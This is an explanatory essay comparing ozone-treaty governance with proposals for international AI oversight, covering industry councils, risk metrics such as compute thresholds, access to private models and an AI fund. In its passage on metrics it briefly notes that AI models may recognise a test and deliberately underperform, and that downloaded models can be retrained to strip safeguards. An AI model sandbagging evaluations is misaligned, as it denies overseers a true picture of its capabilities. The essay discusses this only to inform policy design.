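The industry council that Morse and colleagues propose is the closest published counterpart to TEAP's mix of companies. It would include large developers, smaller firms, companies that build applications and companies that use AI. But the council could add a footnote to the annual report only if all members agreed, so one developer could block an objection shared by every company that uses AI. TEAP's rule that reports must reflect minority views would work better.

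### A number to put in a treaty

Governments have no AI equivalent of ozone depletion potential (ODP), and test scores are a poor substitute. The top score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced scientific reasoning, rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to about 95 per cent in 2026, according to the UN panel. Once several models score that highly, the test can no longer separate them.

AI models may also have memorised the answers from their training data, or may recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it, whereas measuring CFC-11 has no effect on how much ozone it destroys. The ozone depletion potential of CFC-11 stays the same after a factory sells it, but anyone who downloads an AI model can retrain it and remove its safeguards.

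The amount of computing used in training is the nearest thing to a legal metric for AI. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A company can estimate this in advance, as it can with ODP tonnes. But the figure doesn't measure the harm a model could do, and better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computing.

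ODP has been useful in law despite being a crude measure, but ODPs stayed roughly right for decades, while an AI rating could be badly wrong within a year. Governments would need a way to revise AI ratings often, and companies would then lose some of the predictability that makes ODP useful.

Fournier-Tombs wants the panel to measure risk in a way that can be compared from year to year, because otherwise nobody can tell whether policies are working. When the measure has to change, AI evaluators could run each new test on older models, much as ozone scientists recalculated their old recovery dates. Developers would have to keep those models available.

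### Private evidence and rival governments

Ozone scientists found the gap between reported and estimated HFC-23 emissions by measuring the air, without entering a factory. Outsiders can test AI models that developers release for download, but the most advanced models are mostly private. The UN panel says companies design most of their own safety tests, and government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share.

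Tucker and colleagues object that the panel criticises this arrangement but relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. To solve this problem, independent evaluators would first need a right to examine private models, which governments could grant by law. Without that right, even an AI panel with better membership rules would have to judge safety from what developers report, much as if the SAP had only the factories' own emissions figures.

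Rivalry between governments could make such access difficult, at least across borders. Governments increasingly see domestic computing power as a source of national security and influence. Few saw refrigerants that way, and a country that replaced its CFCs did not fall behind a military rival. The concentration of computing power could help in principle, because an agreement between two governments would cover most of the industry. In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent.

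Governments can also act alone, without waiting for an international assessment. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce made Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. Tucker and colleagues criticise this use of executive discretion outside any statutory process.

The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund seems the obvious precedent for supporting countries without a large AI industry, but its purpose was to help countries meet limits they had accepted. The UN Secretary-General has proposed a Global Fund on AI, which the UN's scientific panel on AI says might help countries pool money, data and computing power. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* objects that a country can build its own data centres and still depend on American chips, cloud services and models. An AI fund without agreed limits could widen access to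 the technology, but it would not give governments the same reason to accept controls.
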